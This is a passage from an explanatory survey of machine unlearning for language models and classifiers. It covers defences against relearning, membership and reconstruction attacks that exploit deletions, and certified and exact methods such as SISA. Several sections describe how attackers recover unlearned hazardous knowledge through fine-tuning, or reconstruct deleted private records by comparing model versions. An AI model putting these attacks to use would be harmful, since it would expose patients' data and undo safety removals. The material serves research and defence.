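| Base + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.4% / 60.3% |
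| Base + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 65.0% / 64.8% |
| Base + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% | 65.3% / 64.9% |
| Base + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.7% / 64.5% |

CIR reduces recovery the most. MCU alone reduces it only slightly, and SAM alone reduces it more than MCU but also lowers general ability more. Xiao and colleagues call SAM's benefits limited and inconsistent, which is fair for their results as a whole. In combination with CIR, however, SAM beat MCU on the security questions, while MCU did better on biology and historical dates. When the team replaced the base method with RMU, SAM also resisted relearning better than MCU on biology (33.0% against 39.5%), although MMLU fell to 57.2% with SAM and only to 63.5% with MCU.

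MCU's benefit seems to come from avoiding the dominant directions. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead, accuracy on the security questions after relearning was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone. Between runs that had forgotten equally much, MCU lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% on security and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. Reaching that level of forgetting took 208 training steps with MCU and 96 without it on security, and 231 and 154 on biology.

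CIR combined with MCU also resisted an attacker who had the original model and trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal activations. Accuracy on the security questions rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%, whereas the same attack on a model unlearned with gradient ascent raised it from 25.2% to 58.6%.

### Preparing for later training

*Invariance training* aims to stop ordinary fine-tuning from accidentally undoing unlearning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. The method adds a penalty on the gradient that a fine-tuning task would produce at the unlearned weights, because later training on that task will disturb the model less if the gradient is small. The protection carried over to other tasks, including mathematics and judging the sentiment of reviews. The method needs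 at least one more gradient computation per step, and a penalty on ordinary tasks offers less reassurance against somebody who deliberately trains on texts like the forget set.

*Tamper-resistant training* (TAR) prepares a model for deliberate attack. It uses *meta-learning*, which means training a model based on how it will respond to further training. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning on a copy of the model, checks how much forbidden knowledge returns, and updates the original model's weights to make that attack less successful. If each simulated attack takes 50 steps, one step of the defence requires more computation than 50 ordinary training steps. Fan and colleagues' comparison showed that the model also loses much of its ability on written tasks.

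TAR also protects mainly against attacks like those in the simulation. Deeb and Roger note that its developers had shown it to be vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole model. Deeb and Roger tested a related defence, RepNoise, which fills the representations of harmful texts with noise. When they tried many learning rates and training lengths, retraining recovered about as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model. A defence that only slows down one kind of training can look secure if it is tested with only a few settings.

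### Balancing the two losses for longer

JensUn, the predecessor of JensUn++, doesn't simulate attacks at all. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, train the model to answer forget questions with "No idea". The advantage of the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the more usual Kullback–Leibler divergence is largest at the beginning. If the model gives the next word of the refusal a probability of q, the total size of the gradient on its output scores is

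Kullback–Leibler: 2(1 − q)

Jensen–Shannon: q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q)

Before unlearning, q is tiny. At q = 0.001, the gradient is about 2 for the Kullback–Leibler version and about 0.007 for the Jensen–Shannon version. The retain gradient is zero at that point because the model still matches the original, so nothing counteracts the large initial changes in the Kullback–Leibler version. The Jensen–Shannon version starts with small changes, and its forget and retain gradients then stay at similar sizes, so Singh and colleagues could train for much longer without ruining the model.

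They used 100 facts about five historical topics and a Llama model with 3 billion weights. A fact counted as known if the model gave it away under any of several wordings. Response quality is the rate at which a judge prefers the unlearned model's replies to the original's, so 0.5 means no loss:

| Method | Response quality | Facts known after unlearning | After training on unrelated data | After training on the retain set |
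|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.22 | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| Kullback–Leibler version | 0.36 | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 0.37 | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0.48 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 0.53 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

JensUn's resistance depends on unlearning for long enough. After the default 200 unlearning steps, further training on the retain set brought back nearly a quarter of the facts. Doubling the steps reduced this to 3% without lowering response quality, but the other methods in the table gained little or nothing from the extra steps. At 200 steps, JensUn also lowered accuracy on the retain questions from 60% to 56%, and on MMLU from 59.6% to 57.7%.

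Singh and colleagues also tried relearning on part of the forget set. Training on two of the five topics brought back 5% of the facts about the other three after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. When they unlearned 20 facts about the Salem witch trials and retrained on up to half of them, at most one of the remaining answers returned. Deeb and Roger ran the same kind of test, but their attacker trained on 628 facts instead of at most ten. A larger retraining set might recover more.

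JensUn doesn't fit well with the theory that forgotten knowledge can be restored because unlearning changes the weights too little. Singh and colleagues say that their loss changes the model *less* than the Kullback–Leibler version does, yet the unlearning is harder to reverse and survives storing the weights at 8 and 4 bits. The size of the change isn't the only thing that matters, and which weights change, or in which direction, may matter more.

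### Varying the sentences in the forget set

Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the forget questions in many ways so that the algorithm could no longer succeed by suppressing one sentence pattern. The loss ratio then settled at about 1, meaning that the names became improbable as quickly as the wording around them. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, further training no longer recovered any names.

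Retention improved too, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. The average of TOFU's three scores on the retain set was 0.31 with the reworded questions and 0.16 with the originals. Both scores are poor. Even with rewording, the model gave correct retained answers an average probability of only 0.06. Most of the extra work is in writing the variants, which is easy for question-and-answer pairs but harder for a whole field such as virology, where the forget set is only a sample of the relevant texts.

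### Moving the weights further away

If closeness to the original model makes unlearning fragile, a developer could move the weights further away. Siddiqui and colleagues found that two properties predicted how well an image classifier resisted relearning: the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and whether the loss stays low along the straight line between them. When it stays low, training can easily move the weights back. The researchers used these findings to develop *weight-space regularisation*, which pushes the weights away from the original or raises the loss along that line.

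The resulting classifiers resisted relearning better than those from existing methods. A large move can also destroy retained knowledge, so the developer has to repair the model by training on the retain set. This is practical for a classifier when all its training images are available. A language model's retain set covers only a small part of what the model knows, and training on it can't restore the rest.

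Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when trying to make unlearning survive quantization. Their method, SURE, uses a much larger learning rate but updates only the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients. On the Harry Potter books, it lowered NPO's verbatim score at 4 bits from 66.0 to 0, but the retain score also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient ascent, the model's score on a truthfulness test dropped from 35.1 to 0.2 at full precision, even though its score on the retain questions rose. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the results depend heavily on the settings.

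### Distilling the unlearned model into another one

*Distillation* trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Lee, Foote and colleagues used it to separate an unlearned model's behaviour from the knowledge left in its weights. They first apply any unlearning method that suppresses the unwanted behaviour, then train a student with random starting weights on the unlearned model's outputs. The student learns to copy that model's behaviour without acquiring the hidden knowledge, because that knowledge no longer shows in the outputs.

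Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so the team also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × random noise

The student starts as the unlearned model at α = 0, where hidden knowledge survives, and as noise at α = 1. Values in between destroy some of the hidden knowledge and some of everything else the model learned, and distillation then restores the visible abilities. Adding more noise makes the student more resistant to relearning, but repairing the damage takes more training.

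On small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO's strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining needed and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. Of these defences, it addresses hidden knowledge most directly, but it gives up most of the compute saving that makes approximate unlearning attractive. A hospital could hardly distil its model again for every deletion request, but a company might distil a model with hazardous knowledge once before publishing its weights.

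### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can remove the relevant texts before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. The team reports that safeguards added after training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. It found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

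Filtering avoids the central difficulty of unlearning, because the model never builds other knowledge on the unwanted facts and the developer has nothing to disentangle. An attacker has to teach the model the material from scratch instead of uncovering it. But O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

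The filter also has to recognise the unwanted texts among billions of others, and if it removes too much, the model will lose related knowledge too. Most importantly, the developer has to choose what to filter out before training begins. This is feasible for a long-standing concern such as biological weapons, but it doesn't help a patient who asks for deletion a year after the hospital has trained its model.

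## Why can unlearning expose private data instead of protecting it?

A patient who asks the hospital to delete her record may not want anyone to find out that the model ever trained on it. Unlearning often fails to hide this and can make her record easier to detect. It can also expose patients who never asked for a deletion.

### Clean averages can hide exposed individuals

Most approximate methods adjust a model until its performance on the forget set as a whole looks right. SCRUB, for example, stops when accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on similar unseen data. But an attacker may be interested in only one record.

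Hayes and colleagues made image classifiers forget 200 random images from one CIFAR-10 category. Before unlearning, a population test and their per-image attack, U-LiRA, were both more than 78% accurate at detecting whether an image had been used in training. After unlearning with SCRUB or a method that prunes small weights, the population test's accuracy was below 55%, so the images seemed nearly safe by that test. But U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times as large as the population test's.

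They also measured how unlearning changed the attack's estimated probability of membership for each of 5,000 images. The probability fell for many images, but every unlearning method raised it for some. Whether the attack detects an image also depends partly on chance. For one image, the team built 100 models that learned and then unlearned it, varying only the order of the training data. U-LiRA detected the image in 90 of the models and missed it in ten.

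*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests on random images make unlearning look safer than it is, because models memorise most images only weakly. Its attack, RULI, targets the most memorised images and queries only the final model. RULI compares that model's output on an image with outputs from models that trained on the image and then unlearned it, and from models that never trained on it but unlearned other images.

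The main measure is the *true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate*, which is the share of forgotten images that the attack detects when it wrongly flags 1% of the unseen ones. Suppose an insurer has the records of 10,000 people, and the hospital's model has unlearned 100 of them. One attack detects 60% of the unlearned records but also flags 40% of the others. It flags 60 people correctly and 3,960 wrongly, so the insurer learns almost nothing from a flag. Another attack detects only 20% of the unlearned records but flags 1% of the others, so it is right about 20 people and wrong about 99. If the insurer first narrows the list to 200 people, half of whom had their records unlearned, the second attack flags 20 of that half and one other person.

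Both attacks have an average accuracy of about 60% across the two groups, so you can't tell from accuracy alone whether an attacker can identify a few people with confidence.

On CIFAR-10, RULI had these true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate, where random guessing would score 1%:

| Method | Random images | Memorised images only | Memorised images in a mixed forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
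| Pruning small weights, then fine-tuning | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning on the retain set | 7% | 6% | 22.8% |
| Gradient difference | 4% | 21% | 18.5% |

Three of the four methods exposed memorised images most when the forget set also contained weakly memorised ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this is because averaging the gradients over each batch gives the memorised images too small a correction. A real batch of deletion requests would probably contain both kinds.

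The figures come from single runs, but averages over ten runs are available for SCRUB. In those averages, U-LiRA's rate was 1.1% on random images from one category and 8.6% on memorised images in a mixed set, while RULI's rate on the memorised images was 11.8%. Most of the increase from 1.1% to 11.8% therefore came from choosing different images to attack, and the rest came from the new attack. In small language models that had unlearned short sequences from Wikipedia articles, RULI detected up to 54% of the sequences.

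Researchers who run only a population test can miss all of this. *UNO* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method for image generators, reports that a simple loss test was correct about 53% of the time and detected 1% to 4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. These averages are reassuring, but they don't show that every individual is protected.

### Forgetting too much marks the deleted record

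Suppose a model retrained without the patient's record has a loss of 2.3 on that record, which corresponds to a probability of about 10% for her diagnosis. The original model had memorised the record, so its loss was 0.1, or a probability of about 90%. Gradient ascent raises the loss past 2.3 to 9.0, where the probability is about 0.01%.

If models that never saw the record give it an average loss of 2.3 with a standard deviation of 1, the original loss was 2.2 standard deviations below that average. The loss after unlearning is 6.7 standard deviations above it, so the record now stands out far more. An attacker who assumes that a low loss means membership would conclude that the model never saw the record, but one who looks for an unusual loss in either direction would easily detect it.

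Gradient ascent with a retain loss overshot in the same way on MUSE. To protect privacy, the developer has to stop unlearning when the model's loss reaches that of the retrained model, even though a higher loss would make the model less likely to reveal the diagnosis.

Hayes and colleagues tracked this effect in PaLM 2, a large language model from Google. They fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions and 300 invented examples, which were random strings, private facts such as a person's salary, and false answers to simple questions. Then they tried to make it forget each kind by training it further on the data to be kept. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes through that data. They became easier to detect from the third pass, and by the tenth the attack was as successful as before unlearning. For the private facts and false answers, the attack's accuracy never fell below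 80%.

A developer could try to stop unlearning at a different point for each example. Hayes and colleagues tried this with the random strings, dropping each one from unlearning once its probability fell to the average in models that had never seen it. Many of the dropped strings kept getting less likely, probably because the model was learning to treat every random string as unlikely. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time. This remedy also requires retrained models for comparison.

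Random relabelling can reveal which images a classifier was meant to forget. *LoTUS* (2025) measured the classifier's uncertainty by *entropy*, which is high when it spreads its probability over many labels. After random relabelling, entropy was much lower on retained images than on forgotten ones, so an attacker could tell them apart. The paper calls this the Streisand effect, because trying to hide something draws attention to it. Its own method gave forgotten, retained and unseen images similar entropy, though comparing whole groups can miss individual images that are still exposed.

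### Comparing the model before and after deletion

Even perfect unlearning can reveal a deletion to someone who has used both versions of the model. Suppose the hospital's model gives the patient's diagnosis a probability of 95% before the deletion and 40% after it, while its predictions for people outside the training data barely change. The drop shows that her record was in the training data, even if 40% is exactly what a retrained model would give.

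Deleting a record from a database can expose private data in the same way. If a hospital reports 41 patients with a disease on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that a patient had her record deleted in between can work out that she has the disease.

U-Leak, an attack from 2021, trains a classifier on the outputs of the original and unlearned models. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it could reveal whether a record was in the training data even when the original model alone kept this well hidden. Exact unlearning is also vulnerable. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the leak occurs with SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions. Deleting a record changes only the models trained on it, and the change shows up in the combined prediction.

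These membership attacks require the attacker to have the record already. Hu and colleagues showed that an attacker without it can still learn something about its content. To find out which category of images the developer removed, an ordinary user can prepare about ten images per category that the original model classifies with high confidence, then measure how much that confidence falls after unlearning. The category with the largest fall is probably the one that lost examples. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) infers the forgotten category by comparing the weights of the model's last layer with those of models that the attacker has trained.

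An attacker who has both sets of weights can go further and reconstruct a deleted image. Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so the difference between the two sets roughly reveals the gradient of the deleted data:

estimated gradient = original weights − unlearned weights

The attacker starts with an arbitrary image, computes its gradient in the original model, and adjusts the image until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. An extra term favours smooth images over noise. Hu and colleagues recovered images this way after both retraining and approximate unlearning. They started with the easiest case, in which the developer had fine-tuned the model for one pass and then removed a single image.

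Forgotten data is harder to reconstruct when an approximate method also trains on the retain set, because the change in the weights mixes gradients from the forgotten and retained data. *WARP* (2025) found that the plain attack gave poor reconstructions for these methods, and improved them by filtering out the directions that matched the retained data's gradients.

Hospitals face a similar risk when they use federated learning to train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital computes gradients on its own data and sends them to a central server. *DRAGD* (2025) reconstructs deleted images from the gradients before and after unlearning, and a variant starts the reconstruction from public images instead of noise.

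### Reconstructing deleted text

*TRACE* (2026) extends reconstruction to language models, and its attacker needs no part of the deleted text. It works in three steps:

1. **Find the words.** A language model stores a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The attacker keeps only the tokens whose embeddings changed during unlearning.
2. **Find the beginnings.** The attacker builds many short sequences from these tokens and keeps those that the original model finds likely and the unlearned model finds unlikely.
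3. **Complete the texts.** The attacker extends the best beginnings one token at a time, using the same score.

The score uses perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so a low value means that the model finds the text likely:

score = (perplexity after − perplexity before) / (perplexity before)ᴬ

The exponent A grows with the length of the sequence. If A = 2, a deleted sentence whose perplexity rises from 2 to 50 scores (50 − 2)/2² = 12. An ordinary sentence that rises from 10 to 12 scores 0.02, and gibberish that rises from 1,000 to 3,000 scores 0.002. The attacker divides by the original perplexity raised to the power A because unlearning can also change the perplexity of gibberish by a large amount.

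In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack recovered in full 95% of the TOFU examples that gradient ascent had removed in batches of eight, and 94% when NPO was used instead. The same search using only the original model recovered 29% in both cases, so most of the success came from comparing the original model with the unlearned one. In a test on MUSE, storing the unlearned model at 4-bit precision barely affected the attack.

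The examples were easy to recover because the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on them for several passes. On a smaller model with 1.1 billion weights, the attack recovered 84% of deleted MUSE texts after six passes of fine-tuning and 51% after four. It recovered only a small fraction of the texts against exact retraining. Retraining therefore gives substantial protection against this kind of reconstruction, but not against membership tests that compare the original and retrained models.

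### Unlearning can expose the people who stayed

Many unlearning methods fine-tune the model on the retain set to repair damage, which can make records in that set easier to identify as training data. Suppose retained records have an average loss of 0.3 and unseen records 0.9. Further training might lower the first figure to 0.1 without lowering the second. The wider gap would make the two groups easier to separate with a membership test.

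Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA's confidence increased for more than half of the retained images after SCRUB and the pruning method, and for nearly 70% after gradient difference. These images were from the same category as the forget set, so the share may be lower for less similar images.

In *TC-UMIA*, an attack from May 2026, *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* extends this work to three groups: forgotten, retained and unseen examples. The attack uses the probability of the correct label before and after unlearning. These invented examples show why it needs both figures:

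| Example | Before | After | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 1.58 |
| Retained | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Unseen | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.20 |

The difference alone identifies the forgotten example, but the sum is needed to separate the other two. The attacker trains a small neural network on such pairs from their own models, then applies it to the hospital's.

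The researchers tested retraining, SISA, the pruning method, SCRUB and gradient ascent, and the study used four image data sets and two text data sets. On three of the image sets, the attack put between 57% and 96% of examples in the right group, compared with 33% for guessing. Its best result was against SISA, an exact method. The attack requires an *overfitted* model, which performs much better on its training data than on new data. When neither version of a CIFAR-10 model had overfitted much, the attack was right only 38% of the time.

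The same study ran an older membership attack on retained images before and after unlearning. After SCRUB on CIFAR-10, the share of these images that the older attack correctly labelled as members rose from 81% to 88%, and TC-UMIA reached 89%. The older attack's share rose with all five unlearning methods. But these figures count only members, so an attack could also score higher by labelling more images as members, including unseen ones. The three-way results are better evidence because they penalise such mistakes.

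A patient could use her own deletion request to find out who else is in the training data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a user who requests a deletion and queries the model before and after. The model stays confident about retained images because it has memorised them, while its confidence in unseen images shifts more. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data removed, this difference identified retained images with 91% to 94% accuracy, compared with 82% to 86% for the same test using only one version of the model.

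Unlearning may not cause all of that improvement. Xue and colleagues mainly tested retraining from scratch, and a second training run with a different random start would probably change the predictions on unseen images even without any deletion. Comparing the improvement with the one from two models trained on the same data would show how much the deletion adds.

Deletion can also expose people whose data remains, even without any fine-tuning. A model trained on 20 patients with the same rare disease can learn what they have in common. If 19 of their records are deleted, a retrained model can learn about the disease only from the last patient, so it is more likely to memorise her record. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 and called it the *privacy onion effect*. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* describes how they removed the training examples most vulnerable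 to a membership attack, trained again, and found that some previously safe examples had become vulnerable. An unlearning algorithm can't prevent this by approximating the retrained model more closely, because the retrained model has the same problem.

### Which attacks are realistic?

The attacks require very different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker learns |
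|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA, RULI | The record, probabilities from the final model, and many comparison models | Whether the model unlearned the record |
| TC-UMIA and similar tests | The record, probabilities from both versions, and some comparison models | Whether the record was forgotten, retained or unseen |
| Category inference | Queries to both versions | Which category lost examples |
| Image reconstruction | Both sets of weights | What a deleted image looked like |
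| Text reconstruction | Both sets of weights, or token probabilities from both | The deleted text |

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker would have both versions of the model. Naderloui and colleagues consider access to the final model alone more realistic, because a developer who edits a model releases only the result. Xue and colleagues reply that users need both versions to check that a deletion worked. If the model is already in use, any user can save the old version's answers before the deletion. But the attacker must have asked about the right record beforehand, and needs probabilities rather than just text.

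Reconstruction from weights is a threat mainly from people inside the organisation or at the company that hosts the model. *TRACE* points out that developers often keep old versions so that they can audit or reverse changes. Published models are also at risk because developers can't recall downloaded copies. People with those copies already have everything the original model memorised, but the unlearned version helps them find what somebody wanted to hide. Giving people access only to probabilities, not weights, reduces the threat but doesn't eliminate it. On the smaller model after five passes, recovery of MUSE texts fell from 76% with the weights to 55% with probabilities alone.

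Per-record attacks on large language models are less practical. Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 comparison models for their image tests and say that doing the same for production-scale language models may be too expensive. For the hospital, the most realistic attackers are probably an employee with access to old versions of the model and a user who has saved earlier predictions about somebody they know.

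Handling unlearning requests in batches can weaken one attack while strengthening another. When the forget set grew from 8 to 128 TOFU examples, text reconstruction after gradient ascent fell from 95% to 71%, although a wider search can partly reverse this drop. But TC-UMIA became more accurate as the forget set grew, because removing more data changed the model's predictions more.

### Privacy protection costs accuracy

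Developers can reduce many of these leaks by making the model depend less on individual examples. The TC-UMIA study tested three defences with retraining as the unlearning method. One returns only the predicted label. *Dropout* switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, here 95% of those in the fully connected layers, so that the network memorises less. *Differentially private training* limits each example's gradient and adds noise, with a parameter ε that is smaller for stronger protection. The attack figure is the share of examples placed in the right group, and model accuracy is on new data:

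| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack | CIFAR-10: model accuracy | Film reviews: attack | Film reviews: model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 68% | 74% | 46% |
| Label only | 53% | 68% | 66% | 46% |
| Dropout | 44% | 63% | 50% | 42% |
| Private training, ε = 5 | 35% | 50% | 34% | 31% |
| Private training, ε = 2 | 34% | 47% | 29% | 28% |

Private training reduced the attack's success to about the level of guessing, but it lowered the image classifier's accuracy by 18 to 21 points. Dropout removed almost two thirds of the attack's advantage over guessing for the image classifier and lowered its accuracy by 5 points. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* calls dropout the best balance, which seems reasonable for a developer who wants to reduce the overall risk. That result is less reassuring for the hospital, because the study measured averages over groups, not the risk to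 the most exposed patient.

Xue and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Private training lowered their attack's accuracy to between 49% and 54%, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on new images by 33% to 43%. Stopping training early worked poorly too. After 10 passes, one CIFAR-10 model was 64% accurate, compared with 83% after full training, and the attack was still right 81% of the time.

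Protecting private data can also make a model worse at retaining or forgetting. The pruning method resisted RULI best, but it correctly classified only 45% of the highly memorised images it was supposed to keep, compared with 96% for a retrained model. Adding noise to each unlearning step reduced the average overlap between the reconstructed and deleted texts from 0.88 to 0.41, but it also weakened the unlearning, as the forget set's perplexity fell from 20.2 to 16.3.

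Hayes and colleagues suggest adding privacy noise only when fine-tuning on the retain set. This should limit how much fine-tuning further exposes the people who stayed, and it avoids having to train the whole model privately. The noise wouldn't remove what the original model had already memorised about them, or hide the change in the model's predictions for the patient who left.

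## Do methods with formal guarantees escape the trade-off?

Some methods come with a proof that the model has forgotten, but they lose accuracy or need more storage or computing time. Most of the proofs cover only models much simpler than the neural networks people want to use these methods on.

### Exact unlearning by training in pieces

The best-known exact method is *SISA* (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer divides the training data at random into *shards* and trains a separate model on each one. The developer then classifies a new input by taking a vote across the models' predictions or averaging them. Each record affects only one model, so deleting a record requires retraining only that model.

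The developer also cuts each shard into *slices*. A model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the developer saves its weights after each stage. If a deleted record was in the sixth slice, training can restart from the weights saved after the fifth.

Suppose the hospital has 100,000 records in ten shards, each with ten slices. When a patient asks for deletion, the hospital retrains one model on the remaining 9,999 records in her shard, which is a tenth of the work of full retraining. Slicing reduces this further. With R slices, the average share of the shard's training that the hospital must repeat is

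2/3 + 1/(3R)

or 70% for ten slices, so the deletion takes about 7% of the work of full retraining. In return, the hospital has to store 100 sets of weights and run ten models for every prediction.

The savings shrink when requests arrive together, because they fall in different shards. With S shards and K requests, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ:

| Requests handled together | Share of the ten shards to retrain |
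|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

More shards would help, but each model would then learn from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so each shard contains few images of each. Handling 39 deletions there was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

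Starting every model from one pretrained on public images recovers most of the lost accuracy. With CIFAR-100 split into ten shards, top-1 accuracy fell by about 4 points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1. But every model then depends on the public images, so deleting one of those images would mean retraining all the models from scratch.

If the hospital could predict who would ask for deletion, it could put those patients' records in a few small shards and retrain less. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this may make the model's predictions less fair, because the people most likely to ask for deletion may belong to groups that the model already serves badly.

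SISA has to be in place before training, and it lowers accuracy even if nobody asks for a deletion. Shankar and colleagues call exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models.

### What epsilon promises

*Certified unlearning* accepts a small difference from the retrained model and proves a limit on it. Because training is random, the limit applies to probabilities. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

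Pr[unlearned model is in T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in T] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes δ as a small probability with which the strict limit may fail. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) points out.

Imagine an insurer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital's model once trained on a patient's record and then unlearned it, and a 50% chance that it never saw the record. The insurer examines the final model in any way they like. If δ is zero, this is the most certain they can become that the record was there:

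| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

An ε of 0.1 gives strong protection and an ε of 10 guarantees almost nothing, although the actual leakage may be much smaller than the bound. The guarantee also holds only against people who see just the final model, not those who can compare it with an earlier version.

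The usual way to get a certificate is to prove that the unlearned weights are within some distance Δ of the retrained ones and then hide the remaining difference with random noise. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* uses a standard formula for the noise on each weight:

standard deviation = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With Δ = 0.01, δ = 0.00001 and ε = 0.5, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.1. In a model with a million weights, this noise moves the model a total distance of about 97, nearly 10,000 times the difference it has to hide. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves a limit on the final error that grows with the number of weights in the same way as this distance. Because the noise points in random directions, it disturbs what the model should keep as well as what it should lose.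 A stronger guarantee (smaller ε) or a looser proof (larger Δ) requires more noise.

A certificate doesn't guarantee that the model performs well. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a definition that allows comparison with any procedure that sees only the retain set, not just ordinary retraining. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would satisfy this definition with ε = 0.

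### When the forget data resembles the rest

In some problems, the noise does very little harm to the model's performance. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) analysed a simple method. The developer trains the model until it is very close to the minimum of the loss. After a deletion request, the developer continues training on the retain set until the model is very close to the new minimum, then adds noise.

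Their main results assume that the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, like a bowl. Such a loss has a single lowest point, so unlearning and retraining both end up close to it, and therefore close to each other.

Let n be the number of training examples and α the error that the developer will accept above the best achievable. If the forget data comes from the same distribution as the rest, the method can delete a number of examples on the order of

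n√α

An alternative is to train with differential privacy from the start. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) explains that a model private enough to hide a change of m examples satisfies an unlearning guarantee for deleting any m of them, with no work at deletion time. But this approach can handle only about n√(αε/d) deletions, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of weights. Ignoring constants, for a million examples, α = 0.01, ε = 1 and 10,000 weights, the formulas give 100,000 deletions for the noisy-minimum method and 1,000 for private training.

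The number of weights does not affect the result because the developer gets closer to the minimum when there are more weights to protect. A smaller Δ allows less noise on each weight, so the total noise stays the same. Getting closer takes little extra training when the loss is bowl-shaped. If each step halves the distance to the minimum, getting 1,000 times closer takes only ten more steps. The result is also tight, since no method can delete more than the order of n√α examples at that error.

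### Why one strange record can take longer to unlearn than retraining

The time this method needs depends on the distance between the old and new minima. That distance has no limit for *out-of-distribution forget data*, meaning forget examples that differ strongly from the retain set.

A hospital might train a model with a single weight to learn the average of its data, which contains 999 measurements that average 5 and one typing error of 1,000,000. The trained weight is about 1,005. After the hospital deletes the error, the right weight is 5. Unlearning starts from the trained weight, 1,000 away, while retraining from zero starts only 5 away. Allouah and colleagues prove that for some strongly convex losses, a single example can push unlearning's starting point arbitrarily far off, whatever the retain set contains. An attacker could submit corrupted data and then request its deletion to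 use up the developer's computing time.

They train the original model in a way that limits how far outliers can move it. At each step, the algorithm computes a gradient for every example. For each weight, it discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest, where f is the number of examples the developer expects to delete. If five examples give 1, 2, 2, 3 and 1,000, the ordinary average is 201.6, but the average after removing one value at each end is 2.3. To unlearn, the algorithm still trains on the retain set and then adds noise. The time this takes now depends on how well a model can fit the retain set rather than on what the forget set contains.

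Allouah and colleagues tested both versions on linear regression with 1,000 artificial examples, after adding 1,000 to the labels of the examples to be forgotten. Unlearning took up to ten times as long without the robust training, and a test on Californian house prices gave similar results. However, the developer has to choose f before receiving any deletion requests, and the proof covers at most a third of the data. The algorithm also can't distinguish a typing error from a patient with a very rare disease, and may discard the gradients of both. The model could therefore learn less about unusual patients until unlearning, when their data counts fully again.

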